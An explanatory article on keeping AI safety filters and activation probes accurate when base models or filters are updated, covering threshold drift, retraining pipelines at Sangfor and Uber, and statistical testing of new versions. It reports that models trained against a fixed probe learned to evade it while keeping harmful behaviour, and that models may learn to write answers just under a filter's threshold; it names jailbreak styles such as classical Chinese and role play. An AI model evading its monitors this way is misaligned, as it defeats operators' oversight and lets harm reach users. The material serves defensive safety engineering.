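Keeping the old probe when the base model changes can raise the false positive rate, even if the update is minor. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on open models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in a later version of the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of their 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

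Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The old probe's false positives fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who watched only user complaints would have thought the filter had improved.

AUC, a common quality check, would not have revealed any of this. It measures how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUC stays the same because the order does, but many harmless prompts may now be above the threshold. In the eleven tests where the false positive rate at least doubled or halved, AUC changed by at most 0.006.

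The results are less alarming for the kind of update most operators make, which replaces one chat model with another. In the group of tests that mostly made this kind of update, six of nine stayed within the limits. Eight of the ten large rises came from the other group, which mostly replaced a raw model with its chat version. Shire and Kim warn that the two groups also differed in their data and input format, so the type of update may not explain the gap.

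The operator can easily correct the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and picking the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group, and it needs no new labels. However, the operator needs a labelled set of harmful prompts to measure how many the filter still catches.

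Sometimes a probe becomes less accurate when the language model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two small open models and then changed the models in twelve ways. Compressing the weights to save memory did little harm. Further training did much more, lowering AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the training method. Duan found larger drops than Shire and Kim did, perhaps partly because Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt while theirs averaged over many.

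The information the probes relied on usually survived the update but was represented differently in the activations. In a small set of checks, new probes on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. In a larger test, Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, learned a conversion between their activations, and applied it before the old probe. This repaired all 111 stale cases.

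But repairing the ranking does not correct the threshold. When Shire and Kim applied one version of this conversion, the false positive rate at the old threshold was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator should therefore retrain or realign the probe before setting the threshold.

Both studies used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the exact rates may not hold for commercial systems. They also tested only updates that kept the model's internal dimensions the same. If a new model's activation lists have a different length, the old probe cannot run on them.

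### A base model trained against its filter

Text filters don't depend on activations, but they can become tied to the base model in another way. Developers often train a model to avoid answers that the filter would block. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this can backfire because the model may learn to write answers just under the blocking threshold, where the filter is least reliable. If the filter blocks at 0.5, an answer that scores 0.49 satisfies the training goal as well as one that scores 0.05. If the model learns to write answers near the threshold, more harmful ones get through, and a small change in the score blocks more harmless ones.

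They support the argument with a short theorem. Let *t* be the filter's score, *U*₀(*t*) the value of showing an answer with that score, and *U*₁(*t*) the value of blocking it. Showing an answer becomes less valuable as the score rises, and blocking it becomes more valuable. A well-chosen threshold is where the two are equal. The best the system can do at any score is

*U*(*t*) = max{*U*₀(*t*), *U*₁(*t*)},

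and this is lowest at the threshold. An answer does the system more good if it is clearly safe or clearly harmful.

Their remedy is to reward the model for staying away from the threshold. They add a term to the usual reward for helpfulness, *u*:

reward = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

Ball and Haupt trained four open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 7,880 prompts that mixed jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter and GPT-4.1 to grade the whole system's output. Harmfulness fell for all four models. For the 7-billion-weight model, it dropped from 0.19 to 0.04 on the grader's scale, while helpfulness stayed about the same, at 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 4. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of the models and did not fall significantly for any.

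The experiment is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the diagnosis. Ball and Haupt compared their models with the original ones, not with models trained in the usual way to avoid the filter, so they did not measure how far such models drift towards the threshold. They also trained each model only once.

The remedy risks rewarding clearly harmful answers on the assumption that the filter will catch them. When a variant deliberately pushed models toward such answers to harmful questions, harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter did not catch everything. When the reward was based only on a weaker filter, ShieldGemma 2B, the 7-billion-weight model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

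Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when an operator trains a model around one filter and then replaces that filter, which is the case that matters most for updates. An answer that was far from the old filter's threshold may be close to the new one's, so an operator who has trained the base model this way should test a new filter on fresh answers from that model.

Probes have a similar problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it while keeping most of the harmful behaviour, but that refitting the probe throughout training did change the behaviour. Before relying on any filter, an operator should ask the base model's developer whether scores from that filter, or a similar one, were used in training.

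### Matching the design to the operator

The tutoring service rents its base model, so it has to choose between the two text filters. It has few labelled examples, and its rules are likely to change with each school's demands. A filter that reads the policy at run time therefore suits it better, provided students will tolerate the delay. If traffic grows, the service could run a small trained classifier first and send only the requests it can't classify confidently to the slower filter.

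A company that hosts its own model and handles millions of requests a day has a stronger case for a probe as the first stage. It should keep an external classifier behind the probe and save the labelled examples, which it will need to build the next probe. An adapter makes most sense on a phone or another device with little memory, where the maker can ship the model and its adapter together.

| Design | Speed of a policy change | Running cost | What a new base model requires |
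|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled text | Hours to weeks, for new labels, training and tests | Low to moderate, depending on its size | No retraining, but new measurements of the error rates |
| Classifier that reads the policy at run time | Immediate once the operator has edited and tested the text | High, and higher for long policies | No retraining, but new measurements of the error rates |
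| Probe on activations | Short training run, once the labels are ready | Close to zero | A new or realigned probe, then a new threshold |
| Adapter on the base model | Moderate training run, once the labels are ready | Very little memory, but a second pass through the base model | A new adapter and a new threshold |

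## Building the new version from a confirmed failure

Suppose a teacher tells the tutoring service that its filter blocked a lesson on gas attacks in the First World War. The service first has to confirm the failure, decide what kind it is and choose the smallest change that could fix it. If that change involves the filter's weights, the service also has to create training data and retrain the filter. Then it hands the new version over for testing. Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor's production system handles these steps, and their experiments show how the choice of training examples can create new errors.

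### Confirming the failure

A complaint does not prove that the filter failed. The base model may have refused the request on its own, or the filter may have correctly applied a rule that the teacher dislikes. To check, the service should run the request through the filter alone, record the score and the filter's version, and have someone compare the verdict with the written policy.

Operators also look for failures that nobody has reported. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for the filter on its customer-facing assistants. A stronger model reads the policy and the exchange, then gives its own verdict without seeing the filter's. People review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements before Uber counts anything as an error. They check agreements because the two models can make the same mistake.

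At Sangfor, a security team confirms each failure and writes an evidence package with a description, at least 30 examples, and a boundary between what counts as harmful and what doesn't. In the gambling package, text that coaches people to bet or cheat counts as harmful, but text that studies or discourages gambling doesn't, even if it uses the same vocabulary. All later steps rely on this boundary, so a mistake in it would affect thousands of training examples. The human check also makes it harder for an attacker to get poisoned examples into the training data.

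The operator should set aside some examples for testing before anyone starts on a fix. Uber keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in one group, so that the test does not contain slightly reworded copies of the examples used to make the change. When there are too few reports to train on, *LiSA* (2026) proposes turning them into reusable rules and leaving the filter's weights unchanged.

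### Deciding what kind of failure it is

A filter can miss a familiar harm because the wording is new, or miss a harm it never learned to block. Sangfor treats these cases differently. Asking in classical Chinese how to make an explosive is an example of the first. Asking in ordinary wording which betting system for a dice game is more scientific is an example of the second, because Sangfor's filter had never learned to block gambling advice.

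Sangfor's team finds new jailbreak techniques through customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New harms mostly come to light when a customer complains, as when a bank noticed gambling requests getting through. Sangfor also searches its traffic for them automatically. A program turns each conversation *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

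novelty(*x*) = average of 1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*)) over the ten nearest examples *x′*

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, so a high score means that the training data contains nothing similar. The program keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of training examples do when each is compared with the others. It then groups these conversations by topic and passes any group of at least 30 to the team, which decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

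A detector that looks for strange wording can miss new harms. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a filter when requests look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two of Sangfor's new categories, dangerous safety advice and false claims about which country a territory belongs to, because the text looked ordinary.

The third kind of failure is over-blocking, which can look like a jailbreak problem. Sangfor treated role play as a new jailbreak technique, but its existing filter already caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play requests in the test set. It also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones, or about 430 out of 643. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of the harmful requests and blocked 17.8% of the harmless ones. These test sets drew heavily on the filter's own mistakes, so its error rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. Even so, an operator who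 looked only at harmful role play would have made the filter stricter, when it mainly needed to block fewer harmless requests.

### Changing settings or policy text first

Retraining can change the filter's verdicts on any topic, so it makes sense to try smaller changes first.

| What the operator finds | First change to try |
|---|---|
| Missed requests score just below the threshold, and few harmless ones do | Lower the threshold |
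| The filter followed the policy, but the policy is wrong or unclear | Edit the policy text (a filter that learned its policy in training also needs new labels and retraining) |
| The policy is clear, but the filter misjudges a style or topic | Make new training data and retrain |

A new threshold helps only if the filter already scores the missed requests higher than most harmless ones. The operator can check this by scoring the confirmed failures alongside a stored set of harmless prompts. If the failures score around 0.7 and only 0.1% of harmless prompts score that high, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 may be enough. If the failures score around 0.1 and a third of harmless prompts score at least that high, any threshold low enough to catch the failures would also block a third of the harmless prompts.

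Retuning the old filter is worth trying before replacing it with something more complicated. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a three-threshold setup that sent some answers for a second check blocked 4.0% of harmless test prompts and let the model answer 18.5% of harmful ones. A simpler setup with one threshold, retuned to block the same 4.0%, let the model answer 14.5% of the harmful ones. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same prompts, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones.

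When there are several settings, a program can search for good combinations. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, with frozen weights. The settings were four optional pieces of safety instructions for the model, two about jailbreaks and two about malware, and a filter set to off, block at a score of 0.5, or block at 0.8. (The paper's label for the 0.8 setting is "strict", although it blocks less than the 0.5 setting.) Abdulkadir ran all 48 combinations (2⁴ × 3) on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests, and used the filter's own classifier to judge the results.

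With no instructions and no filter, the classifier rated 48% of the malware exchanges and 98% of the jailbreak exchanges as harmful. Across the grid, the malware figure ranged from 38% to 60%, and the jailbreak figure never fell below 88%. Many of the smaller differences are probably chance, since each figure is based on 50 prompts and a single prompt changes it by two percentage points. With one set of instructions, turning on the 0.8 filter appeared to raise the malware figure from 50% to 52%. This is hard to explain except as noise, because the filter only replaces answers with refusals.

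The automated search used Optuna, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next combination. It ran 24 trials with 10 prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir then tested the best five combinations on the full sets. They did about as well as the best in the grid, and the search took about an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir also reports roughly ten times fewer evaluations, but this counts only the quick trials, which used 720 prompts against the grid's 7,200. Including the final tests, the search used 1,470 prompts, about a fifth of the grid's total.

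The search minimized this score, with each term put on a common scale:

0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmful answers to harmless requests + 0.1 × delay

It doesn't count harmless requests that the system refused, so a filter that blocked everything could score well. The study also uses one classifier as both filter and judge. This classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, so it may rate an exchange as harmful even when the answer is a refusal. This may be why the jailbreak figure stayed near 90% with the 0.5 filter on. The study is better evidence that a search can save time than that the settings it picks are safe.

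*MAS-Guard* (2026) used a search with better safeguards to improve a filter's written instructions. The search could accept only instructions that kept the filter's false positive rate at or below 1%, could not alter the code that measured its results, and did not use the final test data.

Editing the policy can work well if the filter reads it at run time, as Uber's does. Pal and colleagues tested their filter on 2,000 messages written for four imaginary assistants, including one for banking and one for travel. The policy listed what each assistant was for, and the filter was supposed to block everything else. After studying the errors, they clarified the policy's wording once. The false negative rate fell from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the false positive rate stayed at about 3.6%. Nearly all the gain came from requests outside an assistant's job, such as asking the banking assistant to book a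 hotel. The share of attacks caught rose only slightly, from 96.8% to 97.0%.

Adding a list of forbidden requests prevented 27 more misses but caused 46 more wrongful blocks, raising the false positive rate to 8.2%.

The same messages had guided the edit and measured its effect, so Pal and colleagues repeated the test with separate groups. The original policy missed 11.0% of the messages it should have blocked in one half, and the edited policy missed 4.8% in the other. In another test with three groups, a further edit reduced misses from 5.1% to 2.7%, but false positives rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The second edit may have partly replaced one kind of error with the other, though differences between the groups could also explain some of the change.

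In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the operator stops editing once two edits in a row improve the validation score by less than 1%, then freezes the policy file and tests it once on unused examples. Edits also affect posts and requests they were not meant for. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, one model kept the same verdict on 95% of random social media posts as the policy became more detailed, and another did so on 96%. If a service with 10 million requests a day had similar results, several hundred thousand verdicts a day could change.

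Sandoval and Topcu tested how often an operator can avoid retraining the filter. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new type of harm appeared in the traffic, and first tried refitting the small wrapper that corrects their filter's verdicts. Refitting met their standard in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labelled examples. But the standard allowed each error rate to rise by up to five percentage points from its level before the episode, and only 44 of the 79 refitted wrappers caught more harmful content than the old one. They retrained the filter in just one of the remaining episodes. The retrained filter caught 6.3 percentage points more harmful content, but in four of five training runs it blocked too many harmless items until they refitted the wrapper as well.

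### Making training data in pairs

If the filter needs retraining, the operator has to turn a few dozen examples into a few thousand. Sangfor generates about 4,000 per round, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat exists in both Chinese and English, the examples are also split evenly between the two languages. Three language models write the conversations, partly because a single model often refuses to write certain harmful ones.

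For a new jailbreak technique, the system derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests that already have labels. For classical Chinese, for example, the rules replace modern words with archaic ones and direct statements with allusions. Sangfor has more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless plain requests for this purpose, covering ten categories of harm. Each rewritten request keeps its original label, but the system discards harmful requests that look like innocent questions about literature after rewriting. The system also rewrites harmless requests, so classical Chinese appears under both labels.

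For a new harm, the system writes variations on the confirmed examples, and every harmless example is close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. One harmful text advises switching on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart advises opening the windows and leaving. If the harmless examples were about cooking or football, the filter could score perfectly in training by blocking everything that mentions gas leaks, and it would then block good safety advice too.

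In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how much the pairing matters by retraining Qwen3Guard, an open filter, to catch harmful requests phrased indirectly. The training data included 450 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The test used other requests that the base model answered when they were worded indirectly. Karne reset the threshold each time so the filter flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

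| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

In the second row, only harmful examples had been rewritten to be indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless examples the same way removed most of the false positives, though the filter then caught somewhat fewer harmful requests.

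Adding harmless prompts that look suspicious can make a filter miss more harmful requests. Karne trained another version on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording, and it caught 42% of the indirect ones. Adding 1,350 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from a public test set reduced that to 4%. Those prompts were mostly indirect, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as safe. The harmless examples need to match the harmful ones in style, length and vocabulary, but differ in what the person wants.

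Even the best-matched version in the table blocked 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4% for the original filter. Karne halved this rate by adding harmless requests with such words and penalizing the new filter when its scores on harmless text differed from the old filter's. But the new filter then caught fewer of the harmful requests that used persuasion.

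Generated examples can have the wrong label, especially near the boundary. Sangfor's system turns the evidence package into instructions for checking each label, so a model tests a gambling example against the team's definition instead of a general idea of harm. It also checks that examples of a new jailbreak technique cover all ten categories, and that 20% to 30% of the harmless ones are near the boundary. Examples that fail go back for repair. *BARRED* (2026) uses a similar loop. Several judge models give reasons for rejecting an example, and the generator rewrites it until it passes or reaches the limit on attempts.

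### How choosing examples creates errors

Sangfor trains on only part of the batch. The deployed filter first classifies each example eight times, with some randomness. An example is hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. Sangfor keeps every hard example, because the filter still has to learn them.

But most of the hard examples were harmful, because the old filter missed most harmful gambling requests. Training on these examples alone could teach the filter to block too much. Sangfor therefore adds back one easy example for every two hard ones in the class the filter already handles well (here, harmless requests), and one for every four in the class it handles worse.

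Ming and colleagues tested this by changing only the selection. They report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the filter's blocks that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful requests that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful requests blocked, *FP* the number of harmless requests blocked and *FN* the number of harmful requests missed. A perfect filter scores 100. The table shows the results on 357 harmful and 399 harmless gambling requests. The *FP* counts were calculated from the reported rates, and the numbers of harmful and harmless requests from the totals and the sampling rule.

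| Selection | Harmful / harmless training examples | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | about 2,000 / 2,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% (8) | 97.32 |
| Hard examples only | about 1,520 / 560 | 89.92% | 8.77% (35) | 90.06 |
| Sangfor's rates | about 1,900 / 840 | 98.88% | 1.50% (6) | 98.61 |
| Reversed rates | about 2,280 / 700 | 96.64% | 8.02% (32) | 94.00 |

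Reversing the rates left 32 wrongful blocks instead of 6, even though the reversed set was larger. That set contained more easy harmful examples and fewer easy harmless ones, which probably made the filter more likely to block. The role-play results support this explanation. The old filter was weaker on harmless role-play requests, so reversing the rates added easy harmless examples, and the new filter missed about 59 harmful requests instead of 29.

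Keeping only the hard examples lowered F1 on gambling by 8.5 points. Ming and colleagues report a drop of 8 to 9 points on role play too, but their role-play error rates imply a drop of about 5, so the printed F1 may be wrong.

Sangfor's selection step shrinks the training set, from 4,000 examples to 2,740 for gambling, but the experiment does not show that it is more accurate than using the whole batch. On gambling, the results differed by two wrongful blocks and seven missed requests. On role play, the whole batch scored 98.46 and the selected examples scored 98.44. An operator that can train on a balanced batch has little reason to copy the selection step, and one that does select should count the examples with each label afterwards.

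F1 is also a poor guide to what users will experience. It doesn't show whether a filter blocks too much or too little. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested one model that flagged 85% of harmless content and another that missed 54% of harmful content, and overall accuracy scores didn't show the difference. F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test. Nearly half of the gambling test set is harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 12 instead of 98.61.

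### Retraining and handing over

Training an existing filter further on a new threat can make it worse at catching old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) avoids this by training a separate small filter for each new threat and updating only the component that sends requests to the right filter. Sangfor instead trains each new filter from the original Qwen3 model it used for its first filter, using the selected examples from every round so far. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the resulting filter, and the next one inherits nothing from its weights. But Sangfor also has to remove the bad examples, or it would train on them again in every later round.

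A filter that falls short of Sangfor's release gate gets new data or a second stage of training, depending on the size of the gap. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalizes a missed harmful request more than a wrongful block. Sangfor needed it in two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe. An operator who uses a similar penalty should check for new over-blocking.

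A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm the failure and prepare the evidence, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check and select them, and 6 to train on eight high-end graphics processors. The second stage adds about 8 hours, bringing the total to 24. Sangfor's team took 40 to 90 hours per threat to do the same work by hand, labelling data, training the filter, studying its mistakes and starting again. Ming and colleagues say that the system needs roughly a fifth of the manual time, which fits the slowest manual cases better than the fastest. The saving in human work is clearer, since people spend only about 2 hours on each threat. These times exclude the final release review and the period before anyone notices an attack.

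Before April 2026, the team handled three or four new threats a month. From April to June, the system handled 14 of 15 without people having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that generate the examples were weak. The system passed it to the team after two failed attempts. A threat counted as handled if the new filter passed Sangfor's own tests, which covered only single requests or single exchanges, so the result is little evidence of how well the filters stop attacks spread over a long conversation.

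The operator has to set a retrained filter's threshold again before giving the filter to testers. The testers need the exact weights, policy text and threshold that would go live, along with the examples set aside at the start. Uber copies the policy into a fixed snapshot so that later edits cannot change the version under test. Uber also prevents the program that proposes policy changes from altering labels or approving its own proposals.

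## Testing the new version against the old one

The tutoring service's testers now have two filters, the one in use and its possible replacement. If they run both on the same labelled prompts and keep whichever makes fewer errors, they may choose a new filter that blocks a lesson the old one allowed. The teacher who planned that lesson would be worse off, even though the new filter makes fewer errors overall.

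### New mistakes behind a better average

A negative flip is a test case that the old version judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the term for programs that classify images, along with a rate:

negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / all test cases

A positive flip is the reverse, a mistake that the new version corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. An update that corrects 2% of cases and breaks 1% therefore improves accuracy as much as one that corrects 11% and breaks 10%, though the second would annoy many more people.

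Flips occur even without any deliberate change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, the new classifier would get wrong 5.2% of images that the old one got right, with no improvement in overall accuracy. Sangfor trains every version of its filter afresh from the same starting model, so it should expect some flips of this kind in each round.

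New mistakes can do more harm than old ones because people learn to work around the old ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring how well an update fits what users have learned about a system. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a game in which paid players labelled objects with advice from an AI. Players could accept the advice or pay to work out the answer themselves. Halfway through, the accuracy of some players' AI rose from 80% to 85%. Players whose AI began making new kinds of mistakes then scored lower than players whose AI never improved, while players whose AI made only a subset of its old mistakes scored higher. The penalty for errors was heavy, since players lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and gained 4 cents for accepting right advice. The parallel with filters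 is loose because filters don't give advice, but a teacher who has learned which wordings the filter blocks would have to relearn them if its mistakes changed.

When a negative flip affects a harmful input, the new filter lets through something the old one blocked. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured this in Android malware detectors in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. After an update, as much as 3% to 6% of the malware that the old version had detected got past the new one, sometimes even though average performance had improved. Old jailbreaks, like old malware, stay online, where anyone can try them again after an update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can bring back a weakness to deliberately altered inputs. Testers should therefore keep several variants of each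 old jailbreak as well as the original wording.

### Comparing two filters on the same prompts

Suppose the testers run both filters on 10,000 harmless prompts. The old filter blocks 50 and the new one blocks 40, so the false positive rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.4%. But the old filter allowed 25 of the 40 prompts that the new one blocks.

| | New filter blocks | New filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
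| Old filter blocks | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Old filter allows | 25 | 9,925 | 9,950 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The new filter corrected 35 of the old filter's mistakes but made 25 new ones, so most of its blocks will surprise someone, even though it makes fewer of them.

McNemar's test checks whether the improvement could be chance. It ignores the 9,940 prompts that both filters treat alike, because they don't help to tell the filters apart. If the two filters had the same false positive rate, each of the 60 changed prompts would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other. With *b* corrected mistakes and *c* new ones, the test statistic is

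χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) ≈ 1.67

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. If the filters were equally good, a gap of at least this size would appear in roughly one test in five. The testers can't yet say that the new filter blocks fewer harmless prompts, let alone 20% fewer. If the true rates of change matched those in this sample, they would need about 47,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

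There can also be a clear difference for one group even when there is none overall. Suppose that 20 of the 25 new mistakes concern chemistry, but only 3 of the 35 corrected ones do. For chemistry alone, the new filter corrects 3 mistakes and introduces 20 (*p* ≈ 0.0005). It is therefore worse for chemistry students, though better for nearly everyone else.

Checking more groups produces more false alarms. Among 20 groups with no real change, one on average will appear significant at the 5% level. Standard statistical corrections address this, and the testers can also read the newly blocked prompts. Reading 25 of them takes perhaps half an hour, and if most mention the same chemical, the cause will be obvious without statistics.

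### How many prompts a test needs

Low error rates take a lot of prompts to confirm. If a filter's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it blocks none of *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.1%, the testers need this chance to be at most 5% when *f* is exactly 0.1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If the filter blocks none of *n* harmless prompts, the result supports a claim that its error rate on such prompts is below about 3/*n*. About 3,000 prompts are therefore enough to support a claim of 0.1%, and a claim of 0.01% would take about 30,000.

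With one false positive, the testers need about 4,700 prompts to support the 0.1% claim, and with five they need about 10,500. They should choose the number of prompts and the permitted number of errors before they start. If they keep adding prompts until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The smallest possible test also fails many good filters. A filter with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 prompts without an error. A test that uses 20,000 prompts and permits up to 12 errors supports the claim equally well, and the same filter passes it about 79% of the time.

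Public test sets are often far too small for this purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests for over-blocking with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing words common in unsafe requests. A filter that allowed all 250 could still have a false positive rate of about 1.2% on similar prompts. XSTest's deliberately difficult prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but they can't confirm a low false positive rate in ordinary traffic.

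Claims about harmful requests need fewer examples because operators usually accept a higher miss rate. Fifty-nine examples with no misses, or 300 with at most 8, are enough to claim that a filter catches at least 95% of some type of attack. These calculations assume independent examples, so testing 300 rewordings of one attack gives little evidence about whether the filter will catch a different one.

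### Resetting the threshold before comparing

The comparison is fair only if the retrained filter already has its new threshold. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of requests with that score are harmful. Scores tend to rise when the training data contains a larger share of harmful examples or when training penalizes missed harmful requests more heavily. Longer training can push scores towards 0 and 1. The old threshold can therefore block far more harmless requests even when the ranking barely changes, as happened with old probes on new base models.

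The figures in this table are invented to show how an old threshold can mislead.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.1% | 95% |
| New, with the old threshold | 0.80 | 0.3% | 97% |
| New, with a reset threshold | 0.91 | 0.1% | 93% |

At the old threshold, the new filter seems to catch more harm, with more false positives. But when both filters are set to the same false positive rate, the new one catches less. The operator could have caught more harm by lowering the old filter's threshold, without retraining.

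The operator can reset the threshold in the same way as for a probe. For a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the operator scores 20,000 recent harmless prompts and sets the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The true rate could still plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.15%, because the estimate depends on just 20 prompts. The testers then measure the error rates on other prompts, since a threshold tends to look slightly better on the prompts used to choose it.

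Some filters return only a verdict, so they appear to have no threshold. Sangfor's filter gives its verdict in the first token it writes, but the probability it assigns to that token could serve as a score. An operator who uses only the verdict accepts whatever balance between the two kinds of error the latest training run produced. Ming and colleagues compare versions of Sangfor's filter by their verdicts, so some of the changes in their results may come from a shift in how readily the filter blocks, with no change in how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

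Other cut-offs may need resetting too. After each round, Sangfor recalculates the cut-off it uses to search traffic for new harms, so that a harm the filter has learned no longer counts as new.

### Where the flips turn up

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) showed early on how unevenly an update can affect a filtering task. The researchers used five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label text as toxic or non-toxic. They tested four prompts on 1,000 internet comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted each pair of an older and a newer model as an update.

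Overall, 10.9% of verdicts went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved accuracy, 87.9% still made at least one correct verdict wrong, though a single such change among 1,000 verdicts is enough for an update to count.

In the GitHub set, 90% of the broken verdicts were on toxic discussions, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. The updates mostly made the models miss abuse that they used to catch. One update lowered accuracy on GitHub discussions by an average of 16.8 percentage points but raised it on the general comments by 11.8. Ma and colleagues recommend a separate limit for each meaningful group of cases, because a limit on the overall average is too coarse and a rule against any flip would block nearly every update. The models are long out of date and the GitHub set was small, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the advice still applies.

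Rechecking only the borderline cases to save time would have missed most of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found. They ran each input 20 times, and in 63.8% of regressions the model gave the same answer every time. The models were still less consistent on average where verdicts changed.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for better ways to predict which answers an update would make worse. They tested six updates of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals measured the model's confidence, and others measured how far the update had shifted its output. Low confidence was the most useful signal on multiple-choice questions, while measures of the shift helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal worked best for every update, and combining several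 rarely beat the best single one.

A filter's choice between "block" and "allow" is closest to a multiple-choice question, so low confidence may help testers decide which changed cases a person reads first. They still have to run both versions on every prompt. Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky cases back to the old model. An operator could do something similar by keeping the old filter for one subject, but would then have to run two filters.

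A filter that reasons in writing is also harder to test, because it may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this variation by running three OpenAI models 50 times on each of 900 benchmark questions. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate dropped by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three benchmarks, but 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions on each benchmark became reliably worse. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the version labels, the same procedure found almost no changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

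Single runs are much less reliable. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on small open models in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly reported a change in 25% of the questions that had stayed the same. Running every prompt 50 times is impractical for the tutoring service, but it can rerun the prompts whose verdicts changed, along with a random sample of the others. If the filter always gives the same score to the same text, the service can skip the reruns.

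If there are too many flips, the operator can retrain the filter with a penalty for departing from the old one. Yan and colleagues added this to the usual training error:

penalty = λ × Σ [α + β × (1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0)] × distance between the old and new outputs

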